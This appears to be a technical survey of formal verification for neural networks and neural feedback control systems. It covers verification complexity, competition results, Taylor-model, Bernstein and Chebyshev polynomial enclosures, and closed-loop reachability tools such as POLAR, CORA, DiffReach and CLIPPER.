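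According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. They say the problem is hard because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear property is NP-complete, as proved in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex.

The proof encodes 3-SAT as a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a negated variable, 1 − a replaces a. A further term, a − ReLU(2a − 1), is zero on [0, 1] only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A network with one hidden layer can add up all of these, so a fast verifier for every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists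 believe that none exists.

The theorem is about the worst case, and it leaves several things open in practice:

- It does not make bounds slow to compute. CROWN's running time grows only polynomially, and the price is that it sometimes answers "unknown".
- It does not make every network hard. With five inputs, for example, a single hidden layer of 100 neurons can produce at most 79 million of its 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns.
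- It does not even make typical encoded 3-SAT problems hard. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 random ones with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

It does rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, unless that common belief is wrong. A counterexample is short and anyone can check it by running the network, but a branch-and-bound proof that none exists may need exponentially many cases.

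### Results from the verification competitions

The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems. Their networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Many problems require checking whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. Others require checking whether a network's prediction moves in the right direction when an input rises, whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within its physical limits, or whether a controller stabilizes a drone. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in 2026.

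The 2026 edition had 30 sets of problems. On the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Claim | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | A stability condition holds in a region of states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate's conditions hold in the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
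| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is right in given encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Class survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Class survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Class survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Class survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

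The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of the claims about it allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, left out the claims that a basic CROWN-style method could prove, so those results understate what the tools can do on ordinary images. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems in a set about indoor robots, but the camera in those problems moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree.

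Verification tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues recall that checking a property originally took between seconds and days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property. A deliberately simple entry, which used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so most needed more than a single round of linear bounds.

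Wider networks are still harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim, it timed out on 6.6% of the claims about one CIFAR-10 classifier and 14.3% of the claims about a wider version.

Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in 2026 and received no penalties. The organizers rejected answers from several other tools because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one rejected answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, far more than any other tool. That result deserves some caution because ACT had ten answers rejected elsewhere, and the transformer set contains hardly any known counterexamples that could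 expose a false proof.

Verification tools contradicted each other on at least one of 50 claims about a cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the claims, while two other tools refuted 17, for a total of 51. No tool lost points for this, probably because the rules give full marks to a counterexample that violates the claim only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001 and don't count it against a proof.

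## Polynomial bounds with an error term

An output range, however tight, discards the information about which state produces which command, and this matters once the command acts on the plant. Consider a system whose state x starts in [−1, 1] and whose next state is x + 0.5u, where the network's command u is always within 0.1 of −x. The first command then lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. Adding half of this range to the range of x by interval arithmetic gives [−1.55, 1.55], although the controller pushes the state towards zero. After ten steps the bound has grown to about ±63. If the analysis instead keeps the relation u = −x + e, with e in [−0.1, 0.1], the next state is 0.5x + 0.5e, which lies in [−0.55, 0.55], and the bound shrinks to about ±0.1 after ten steps.

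Linear bounds can preserve the relation between a network's input and output when the network is nearly linear over the set. A polynomial with an error term can also follow a curved relation. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides closed-loop verification tools into those that enclose only the range of reachable states and those that enclose the function mapping each starting state to the state it leads to.

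*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) compares polynomial bounds with plain output ranges on TORA, a benchmark in which a motor steadies an oscillating system by turning a mass. The controller had 300 neurons and issued one command per second. Passing only the network's output range to the plant made the enclosure uselessly large after two commands, even though the starting box was only 0.01 wide in each coordinate. With a polynomial in place of the range, the enclosure stayed tight for all 20 commands. The range-only method failed on all ten of the paper's main benchmarks.

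### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a box D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The polynomial carries the dependence on x, and the remainder covers whatever the polynomial misses. The usual choice for p is the Taylor expansion of f around the centre m of the set. In one variable, with an expansion of degree N on [m − w, m + w], the error is at most

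M w^(N+1) / (N+1)!,

where M is the largest absolute value of the (N+1)-th derivative on the interval. For example, sin x on [−0.5, 0.5] equals x − x³/6 to within 0.5⁵/120, or about 0.0003.

With several variables, a first-order expansion already leads to a sum over all pairs of them. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) bounds the error in a plant's equations by

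½ Σ ρᵢ Hᵢⱼ ρⱼ,

where ρᵢ is half the width of the set in variable i and Hᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the size of the second derivative with respect to variables i and j. Halving all the widths therefore cuts the remainder to a quarter or less.

Taylor models can replace numbers in a calculation. To add two of them, one adds the polynomials and the remainders. The product of (p, I) and (q, J) has the polynomial pq and the remainder

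I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J,

where B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p. Let p = x and q = 1 − x on [0, 1], each with a remainder of [−0.1, 0.1]. The product is x − x² with a remainder of [−0.21, 0.21]. Tools cap the degree to keep the polynomials small, and move the range of each term above the cap into the remainder. With a cap of one, −x² goes into the remainder, which grows to [−1.21, 0.21].

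The remainders are plain intervals, so they still suffer from the dependency problem. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that the error can become large when remainders pass through several Taylor models in a row. The remainder also has to be proven to contain the approximation error, because a remainder estimated from samples gives only an estimated bound.

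### The Bernstein form

A verifier must decide whether a polynomial stays below zero on a whole set, and checking the ends of the set is not enough. Let t run from 0 to 1 across a range of starting states, and let the constraint value be g(t) = t − t² − 0.1. At both ends g is −0.1, so both tests pass, but at t = 0.5 it reaches 0.15 and the constraint fails. Interval arithmetic helps little here, because the dependency problem widens its bounds on g to [−1.1, 0.9].

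The Bernstein form rewrites the same polynomial in a way that exposes its range. For a polynomial a₀ + a₁t + … + aₙtⁿ on [0, 1], it is

p(t) = Σ (from i = 0 to n) bᵢ C(n, i) tⁱ (1 − t)^(n−i),

with coefficients

bᵢ = Σ (from j = 0 to i) aⱼ C(i, j) / C(n, j).

The terms that multiply the bᵢ are never negative on [0, 1] and add up to 1. So p(t) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The first and last coefficients equal p(0) and p(1).

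For degree 2, the coefficients are a₀, a₀ + a₁/2 and a₀ + a₁ + a₂. In the failing example, they are −0.1, 0.4 and −0.1. Evaluating g at 0.5 shows that the constraint is violated. The positive coefficient alone doesn't show this, because 0.4 is only an upper bound on g.

Now let g(t) = t − t² − 0.3, whose true maximum is −0.05. The constraint holds everywhere, but the verdict is "unknown" because one of the coefficients −0.3, 0.2 and −0.3 is positive. Halving the interval settles it, and the new coefficients come from averaging neighbours. The averages of −0.3 and 0.2 and of 0.2 and −0.3 are both −0.05, and so is the average of those two. The left half therefore has the coefficients −0.3, −0.05 and −0.05, and the right half has the same numbers in reverse. All are negative, which proves the constraint for every t from 0 to 1.

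The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables, because a polynomial of degree 3 in each of m variables has 4ᵐ Bernstein coefficients, or 4,096 for 6 variables and almost 17 million for 12.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Some tools attach the polynomial to a set of states instead of a function. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Its sides are flat and it is always convex. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors:

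c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ, with all α and β in [−1, 1].

Here c is the centre, Gᵢ and Hⱼ are fixed vectors, and the whole numbers Eₗᵢ are exponents. Different coordinates can share the same α, which preserves the dependence between them. The β terms represent the remainders. For example, (α, α² + 0.05β) describes a thin band along a parabola. The smallest upright box around the parabola has area 2, although the curve has zero area.

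*Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), by Kochdumper and Althoff, introduced the compact version of polynomial zonotopes, which uses a table of exponents. Every operation that reachability analysis needs produces another such set, and the computation required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), by Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, then passed these sets through networks by replacing each neuron with a polynomial. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) notes that polynomials reduce the conservatism of linear bounds but need more computation.

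### From a network to a polynomial

Early methods fitted one polynomial to the whole network. Dutta and colleagues did this for ReLU networks:

1. Run the network on sample inputs from the current set and fit a polynomial to the outputs by least squares.
2. Replace the polynomial with a piecewise-linear function and prove, with interval-style arithmetic, that the two differ by at most ε.
3. Use mixed-integer linear programming to bound the difference between the piecewise-linear function and the network.
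4. Widen the resulting interval by ε at both ends.

The samples only influence how well the polynomial fits. An unlucky choice makes the remainder wider but never makes it wrong, because steps 2 and 3 cover every input in the set. On a TORA starting box 0.1 wide in each coordinate, the method produced

u = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + quadratic terms,

with an error of at most 0.018. All ten quadratic coefficients are below 0.001, so the network is nearly linear on a set this small. The method had trouble with large starting sets, which need either a high degree or a wide remainder, and with runs that drift apart.

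*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) dropped the restriction to ReLU. Its polynomial looks like the Bernstein form, but the coefficients are the network's outputs on a grid of inputs, so the result is an approximation of the network rather than an exact rewriting. For t − t² at degree 2, for example, the sampled values are 0, 0.25 and 0, and the resulting polynomial is ½(t − t²), half the true value.

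Any network with a Lipschitz constant L then has a proven remainder. For inputs with ranges of width w and degrees d₁, d₂, …, the error is at most

(L/2) · w · √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …).

This bound is very loose. With L = 10, w = 0.1 and two inputs, it is 0.41 at degree 3, and reducing it to 0.01 would take degree 5,000 in each input. ReachNN therefore relies mostly on a second bound. It divides the input box into small boxes, measures the error at the centre of each, and adds L times a small box's diagonal to the largest error measured. This is the covering argument again, applied to the approximation error instead of the constraint. Keeping the added term below 0.001 in the example takes about two million small boxes with two inputs and about 2 × 10²⁰ with six.

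Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues say that methods based on sampling the whole network cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions, and that layer-by-layer methods have superseded them. (Dutta and colleagues did treat a quadrotor with 17 state variables, but from a starting box at most 0.01 wide.)

The tool POLAR (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) works through the network layer by layer. It starts with a Taylor model of the network's inputs, written in terms of the starting state. At each layer, it applies the weights to get a Taylor model of every neuron's input. It then replaces each activation function with a polynomial in one variable plus a remainder, substitutes in the Taylor model of the neuron's input, and passes the result to the next layer. Because each approximation involves only one variable, the number of samples no longer rises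 sharply with the number of inputs.

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so POLAR samples it to build a Bernstein polynomial p on the neuron's input range [a, b]. If a < 0 < b, this polynomial never falls below the ReLU, because the ReLU is convex, and the gap between them is widest at zero, where it equals p(0). The Taylor model is therefore

ReLU(x) ∈ p(x) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

On [−1, 1], degree 1 gives p(x) = (x + 1)/2, the same upper line that CROWN uses, with p(0) = 0.5. Degree 2 gives p(x) = (x + 1)²/4, with p(0) = 0.25, so the band around the ReLU is half as wide. The band narrows slowly at higher degrees because a polynomial is smooth and the ReLU has a kink. A band of width 0.01 would need a degree of about 1,600.

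For smooth activation functions, POLAR computes both a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial, substitutes the neuron's input into each, and keeps the one with the smaller remainder. It has to compare them after substitution because a smaller initial error doesn't guarantee a smaller remainder. Huang and colleagues give two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where the one with the smaller initial error ended up with a remainder almost twice as wide.

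POLAR also delays turning remainders into plain intervals. In the earlier example of layers that turn (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), the excess width disappears if the program multiplies the layers' matrices first and then applies the product to the original box. POLAR therefore stores each remainder with its matrix as a symbolic remainder.

On a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, POLAR enclosed the reachable states for 50 control steps in 21 minutes. Verisig 2.0, which also passes Taylor models through the layers, needed more than five hours for three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. When Huang and colleagues switched off either the symbolic remainders or the Bernstein polynomials, POLAR could not finish from the largest starting set, although it had used Bernstein polynomials for only about 3% of the neurons.

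POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, processes the neurons of a layer in parallel and handles ReLU faster. For one small benchmark, a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh neurons, the published times are 589 seconds with ReachNN, 13 with POLAR and 0.2 with POLAR-Express, though not all were measured on the same machine. Wang and colleagues used POLAR-Express to obtain a proof for a cruise control in about three seconds. They also combined α,β-CROWN with a tool for the plant, but passed on only the network's output range, and that combination returned "unknown" after half an hour. Passing on only the range loses the link between state and command, and without that link even the strongest verifier for isolated networks can fail in a closed loop.

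In the same comparison, CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, matched POLAR-Express on several problems and beat it on some. However, its enclosures for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated runs, so the software was unsound in that test, regardless of the mathematics behind it. Work on Taylor models has continued since. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, for example, uses them for plants whose equations are themselves learned networks.

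### Where Taylor expansions stop working

Many networks use tanh neurons, and their Taylor expansions have a limit that no increase in degree can overcome. Around zero,

tanh x = x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − 17x⁷/315 + 62x⁹/2835 − …

At x = 2, the Taylor series of tanh around zero gives 2, −0.67, 3.6, −3.3 and 7.9 after one to five nonzero terms, while the true value is 0.96. The series diverges there because tanh, although smooth on the real line, has poles in the complex plane at ±iπ/2, where it becomes infinite. A Taylor series converges only inside the largest disc around its centre that contains no pole. Here that disc has radius π/2, or about 1.57, so a single expansion at zero can't cover the interval [−2, 2].

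Chebyshev expansions avoid this limit. They use the polynomials T₀(s) = 1, T₁(s) = s and

Tₖ₊₁(s) = 2s Tₖ(s) − Tₖ₋₁(s),

all of which stay between −1 and 1 when s does. On the interval [m − w, m + w], a function becomes

g(x) = c₀ + c₁T₁(s) + c₂T₂(s) + …, with s = (x − m)/w.

Dropping a term changes the value by at most the size of its coefficient. For the parabola t − t² − 0.3 on [0, 1], the expansion is −0.175 − 0.125T₂(s). It shows at once that the range is [−0.3, −0.05], without any halving. (With more terms, adding up the coefficients can overestimate the range.)

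A Taylor expansion is most accurate near its centre, whereas a Chebyshev expansion spreads its error over the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, worked out what this means for certificates. Let d be the distance from the centre to the nearest pole and w half the width of the set. The Taylor error changes roughly like (w/d)ᴺ as the degree N rises, so it shrinks if w < d and explodes if w > d. The Chebyshev error is at most

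4M ρ^(−N) / (ρ − 1),

where ρ > 1 sets the size of an ellipse with its foci at the ends of the interval and M is the largest absolute value of the function on that ellipse. The ellipse has to avoid the poles, just like the disc, but it can be as flat as necessary. Some ellipse therefore always fits, as long as no pole lies on the interval itself. With a pole directly above the centre, ρ can be anything below

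d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

For tanh on [−2, 2] this limit is 2.06, so each additional degree roughly halves the error. For wider sets the limit is closer to 1, and the required degree grows about in proportion to the width.

The table gives the largest error that Xie and Alanwar found for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]. Because tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1, this is the same problem as tanh on [−2, 2], except that the sigmoid's errors are half as large.

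| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The constant 0.5 is off by at most 0.48 on this interval, so even the degree-4 Taylor polynomial has a larger worst-case error than the constant. Sampled Bernstein polynomials do converge, but very slowly.

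Xie and Alanwar proved that, for a permitted error tol and a high enough degree N, a Taylor expansion can cover a half-width of at most about d · tol^(1/N), which approaches d as N grows but never exceeds it. For the sigmoid, d is π. With a permitted error of one millionth, they measured a Taylor limit of 1.42 at degree 16 and 2.4 at degree 48. The Chebyshev limit passed π at about degree 20 and reached 5.7 at degree 48.

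A more extreme case is the Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²), on [−1, 1]. Its poles at ±0.2i are five times closer to the centre than the ends of the interval are. At x = 1 the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is 1 − 25 + 625 − … − 25⁵, about −9.4 million, while the function is 0.04. The remainder must cover this difference, so the Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, compared with 1.3 times for the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree.

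### Sharp gates, and cases without a difference

The cap matters most for gates, which are smooth switches that blend two modes of control. Suppose a car changes from normal following to hard braking through σ(x/τ), where x is the difference between the actual gap and a threshold. A smaller τ makes the switch sharper and moves the poles, which lie at ±iπτ, closer to the real line. For a set of states centred at a distance m from the threshold, the cap is

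√(m² + π²τ²).

With τ = 0.25 metres, a Taylor expansion centred on the threshold covers less than 0.79 metres on either side, and halving τ halves this distance. An expansion centred ten metres from the threshold can cover up to ten metres on either side. The distance is therefore shortest at the threshold, where the controller changes its behaviour.

The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev expansions hardly matters for many other systems. If the plant and controller consist only of polynomials, there is nothing to approximate, and Xie and Alanwar found no difference in 280 paired runs. Sines, cosines and exponentials have no poles, and in Xie and Alanwar's analysis Chebyshev expansions can at most about double the width that a given degree covers. For the gravity term in an orbit, whose singularity lies on the real line, neither method has a cap, and the certifiable starting sets differed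 by 2%. ReLU networks have kinks instead of poles. The two methods performed equally well on one ReLU controller in a closed loop, and Taylor did slightly better on single ReLU layers.

Taylor and Chebyshev expansions both work very well on small sets, even with tanh or sigmoid neurons. On published benchmarks, including TORA and a cruise control, both methods proved every specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. They differed only after Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting sets. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version worked up to 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times.

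### Closed-loop verdicts that change

Xie and Alanwar also tested an oscillator whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²). Both state variables had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and finish within ±0.5. From one large starting set, the degree-4 Taylor enclosure grew out of control at step 17 and the verdict was "unknown", while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree proved that both requirements were met. The verdicts were the same for a second oscillator, with a sigmoid gate in its damping, where the Taylor enclosure failed at step 21.

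Such reversals occur only in a narrow band of starting sets. On these two systems, the largest set that the Chebyshev version could certify was 9% to 22% wider than the Taylor version's. For a single function, the standard error bound at degree 4 is 16 times smaller with Chebyshev than with Taylor, but most of that advantage disappears in the loop. After each step, the program encloses the remaining errors in an axis-aligned box, and these boxes grow from step to step with either expansion.

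Xie and Alanwar's own corrections also reduced the gap. In their first runs, the Chebyshev version certified sets 33% to 38% wider than the Taylor version did, but the Taylor remainders for the gates were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors. Better formulas for these remainders removed much of the apparent advantage. Splitting the starting set can also help Taylor models. On the first oscillator, just below the Chebyshev limit, two pieces matched a single Chebyshev set, at twice the running time.

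Splitting is harder to rely on when a network has many layers and inputs, and using a polynomial at all then matters more than which type it is. Xie and Alanwar tested a classifier of handwritten digits with six layers of 200 tanh neurons by varying the contrast of 60 images by up to 30%. The Chebyshev version proved that the answer stays the same over the entire range for 58 images, the Taylor version for 52, and interval arithmetic for none.

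Their closed-loop proofs apply to a discrete-time model that advances the plant with a standard numerical integration formula. A proof about the continuous motion would also need to enclose the formula's error at each step and the states between the beginning and end of the step.

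## Reachable sets of the closed loop, at and between control updates

The reachable set at time t consists of every state the closed loop can be in at that time if it starts in X₀. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute enclosures of it, one control period at a time. A flowpipe is a sequence of these enclosures, each covering a whole time interval. If g(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in every enclosure, the constraint holds throughout the run, including between control updates.

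### One control period

Suppose a tool has an enclosure X of all states the system can be in when the controller takes a reading. It then works through the following steps:

1. Bound the network's command over X, preferably as a function of the state plus an error term.
2. Hold the command constant for the period. The usual device is to add u to the list of state variables, with u' = 0.
3. Integrate the plant's equations from X, in one or more short time steps, and enclose all states that occur during each step.
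4. Check the constraint on each of these enclosures.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new X and start again.

For the cruise control, with a period of 0.1 seconds and a run of five seconds, the tool goes through this loop 50 times.

Step 3 uses validated integration, which returns a set that provably contains the exact solution for every starting state in X at every instant of the time step. An ordinary simulator is not enough because it starts from a single state and returns approximate values at separate instants.

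### Covering every instant of a time step

Validated integration works by guessing an enclosure and then proving it correct. For example, the inverted pendulum from the competition has equations θ' = ω and ω' = 2 sin θ + 8u, where θ is the angle from the upright, ω is the angular speed and u is the motor torque. It starts with θ in [1, 1.175] and ω in [0, 0.2], and the control period is 0.05 seconds. For illustration, we assume that the network's torque lies in [−0.6, −0.5].

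We guess that θ stays in [0.95, 1.2] and ω in [−0.3, 0.3] for the whole period. While this holds, θ' lies in [−0.3, 0.3] and ω' in [−3.18, −2.13]. Within 0.05 seconds, θ can therefore move by at most 0.015, while ω can fall by at most 0.16 and cannot rise. This puts θ in [0.985, 1.19] and ω in [−0.16, 0.2], strictly inside the guessed box.

Therefore, no run can leave the guessed box during the period. To leave, a run would first have to reach the edge, but the rates above would apply until that moment, so the state would still be in the smaller box, away from the edge. A second pass starting from the smaller box narrows θ further, to [0.992, 1.185]. If the check fails, the tool tries a larger guess or a shorter time step.

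A single box for the whole period is a coarse enclosure. Most tools for the plant therefore use Taylor models with the elapsed time τ as an extra variable. They build the polynomial by Picard iteration, which inserts the current approximation into the plant's equations, integrates over time and repeats. Starting from constant values θ₀ and ω₀, two rounds give

θ(τ) ≈ θ₀ + ω₀τ + (sin θ₀ + 4u)τ².

The tool then picks a trial remainder I₀ and runs the polynomial plus I₀ through one more round. If the resulting remainder lies inside I₀, the Taylor model contains the exact solution, for the same reason as in the box example. DiffReach, from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, enlarges I₀ until this check succeeds.

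The finished formula holds for all τ from 0 to the end of the time step. The tool checks the constraint over that whole range and starts the next step from the formula's value at the final τ. According to Sasaki and colleagues, on a benchmark where a simple car reaches its target only at the last moment, JuliaReach evaluates the Taylor model at exactly ten seconds instead of over the last time interval, which gives a tighter result.

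Refutations also need validated integration, because the simulator's errors could produce a spurious violation. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute an enclosure around the violating run before they report a claim as false.

### The wrapping effect

Each period starts from the enclosure that the previous one produced, so any excess in that enclosure carries over. One source of excess is the shape of the sets. If a tool stores states in upright boxes and the dynamics turn a square box by an angle φ, the tool has to enclose the tilted box in a new upright one, which is wider by a factor of cos φ + sin φ. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

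For the car that drifted out of its lane, offset and heading move around a circle once the heading is suitably rescaled. If each time step turns the set by three degrees, the true set returns to its starting position and original size after 120 steps. If the set is instead enclosed in an upright box, each new box must contain the previous one after it has turned. The box therefore grows by about 5% per step, and after 120 steps it is about 350 times too wide.

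Growth of 5% per step amounts to a factor of 11 after 50 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁰ after 500. The rate is only an illustration, but the competition includes runs of both lengths, with 50 control periods for the cruise control and 500, of 0.02 seconds each, for a cart that balances a pole. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent updates make the enclosures for the cart too wide. Only CORA verified the cart benchmark, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

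In a real loop the growth rate can itself increase. A wider set of states makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds on the command, which widens the next set of states. An enclosure that looks reasonable for many steps can then blow up within a few more. (Some growth is real, of course, because neighbouring runs of an unstable plant do drift apart.)

### Keeping the starting state in the formula

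A tool can avoid much of this growth by computing each step from the original box instead of the previous step's box. If R is the matrix for one turn, the state after k steps is Rᵏx₀, where x₀ ranges over the original box. The tool computes Rᵏ and draws a new box only to check the constraint. That box is at most √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the original, however many steps there are.

In practice every step also adds an approximation error, and the result depends on how the tool handles it. The table shows how far the final enclosure can extend to either side. It assumes a starting box that extends 0.1 to either side of its centre, an error of at most 0.001 per step in each coordinate, and 5% growth each time the tool redraws a set as a box.

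| What the tool carries forward | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A new box for the whole set | 1.4 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| A formula in the starting state, plus a box for all errors | 0.35 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| A formula in the starting state and every single error | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Keeping only the dependence on the starting state symbolic gives a much better result after 50 steps, but the box of errors is also subject to wrapping and eventually dominates. Keeping every error as a separate variable prevents this, but with two coordinates it adds 1,000 variables over 500 steps. Practical tools therefore keep only a limited number of errors separate and merge the rest. DiffReach keeps a short window of them, much like the symbolic remainders in POLAR.

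### Where the network meets the plant

The analysis must also preserve the dependence on the starting state through the network at every control update. CORA does this by using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. The command is then expressed in the same factors as the state, so the tool doesn't have to convert between set representations. JuliaReach instead uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

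CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and the plant with Flow\*, an established program for Taylor models. The network part can run on a graphics processor and handle very large networks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* counts it among tools that typically connect the two parts only through intervals, for example by converting the Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN. Both descriptions can be right if the tool loses the dependence tracked by the Taylor models when it passes the state to the network, but still expresses the network's command as a function of the state.

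DiffReach, published in May 2026, avoids the conversion. It writes the state as

x = c + Az + r,

where z stands for variables between −1 and 1 that describe the set, and r is the remainder. It then treats this formula as an additional first layer of the network, so CROWN bounds the command directly in terms of z. The upper and lower bounds must have the same slope, which may loosen them but makes the result another formula of the same kind.

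DiffReach also limits its polynomials to linear terms and, optionally, products of time and a state variable. Every enclosure of n state variables then consists of roughly n² numbers in a fixed arrangement, so a graphics processor can compute many of them at once. In a test with 128 random starting sets and ten time steps, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN applied to all steps jointly, and its enclosures were slightly looser.

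Its running time grows slowly with the number of state variables. One hundred steps took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72. For the six quadrotors, the position enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The true excess is probably smaller, because simulated runs never quite fill the reachable set. On a robot arm with ten joints, the enclosures of the hand's position were 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the simulated range, and cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this ratio to about 1.5.

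Enclosures are still loose over long runs. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, their median volume was 1.9 times that of the simulated sets at the normal run length, and 18.6 times when runs were five times as long. These figures exclude runs whose enclosures became infinitely large, which happened in 42% of cases. Cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the ratio for the longest runs to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

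Engineers can also use DiffReach during training, because it computes how each weight of a network affects the size of the enclosures. Networks trained with a penalty on large enclosures had much tighter reachable sets and performed only slightly worse than ordinary networks.

The tool immrax takes a simpler approach, representing a box by its lower and upper corners and deriving equations for how the corners must move so that the box always contains every possible state. A single run of this enlarged system gives a whole flowpipe. This took 0.12 seconds for the cruise control, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the other three tools in the competition. However, the boxes can be larger than the set of states the system can reach. In a comparison with DiffReach on a quadrotor, up to 95% of immrax's enclosures became infinitely large. A newer version replaces the upright boxes with polytopes,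 which are sets with flat sides, and adapts them to how the system moves around a central run.

### Bounding the whole run at once

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, treats the entire run as one computation that chains together a copy of the network and the plant's equations for each time step. It encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between two planes, much as CROWN encloses a neuron between two lines. Backward substitution can then run from the last state to the starting state through both the network and the plant.

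The planes require a range for every intermediate state. CLIPPER gets these ranges from a quick first pass that computes a new box at each step. If the boxes are enough to prove the claim, it stops. Otherwise, it uses backward substitution to tighten the bounds at the steps where the check failed.

If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER applies branch and bound. It can split the starting set or a neuron, as verifiers for isolated networks do, but it can also split the range of a state partway through the run. For example, it could treat runs in which the car's speed is above 1.2 metres per second at step 15 separately from the others. It then recomputes the later bounds for each half. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing such splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, and took 15% to 25% longer.

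CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition's problems. The simple car's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, so most of the looseness came from the plant.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, all converted to discrete time. By their count, CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and the other three tools four each. CLIPPER proved the claims in six of its ten problems. The claims in the other four are false in discrete time, and for those it only had to compute reachable sets. No tool solved the remaining two problems, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking.

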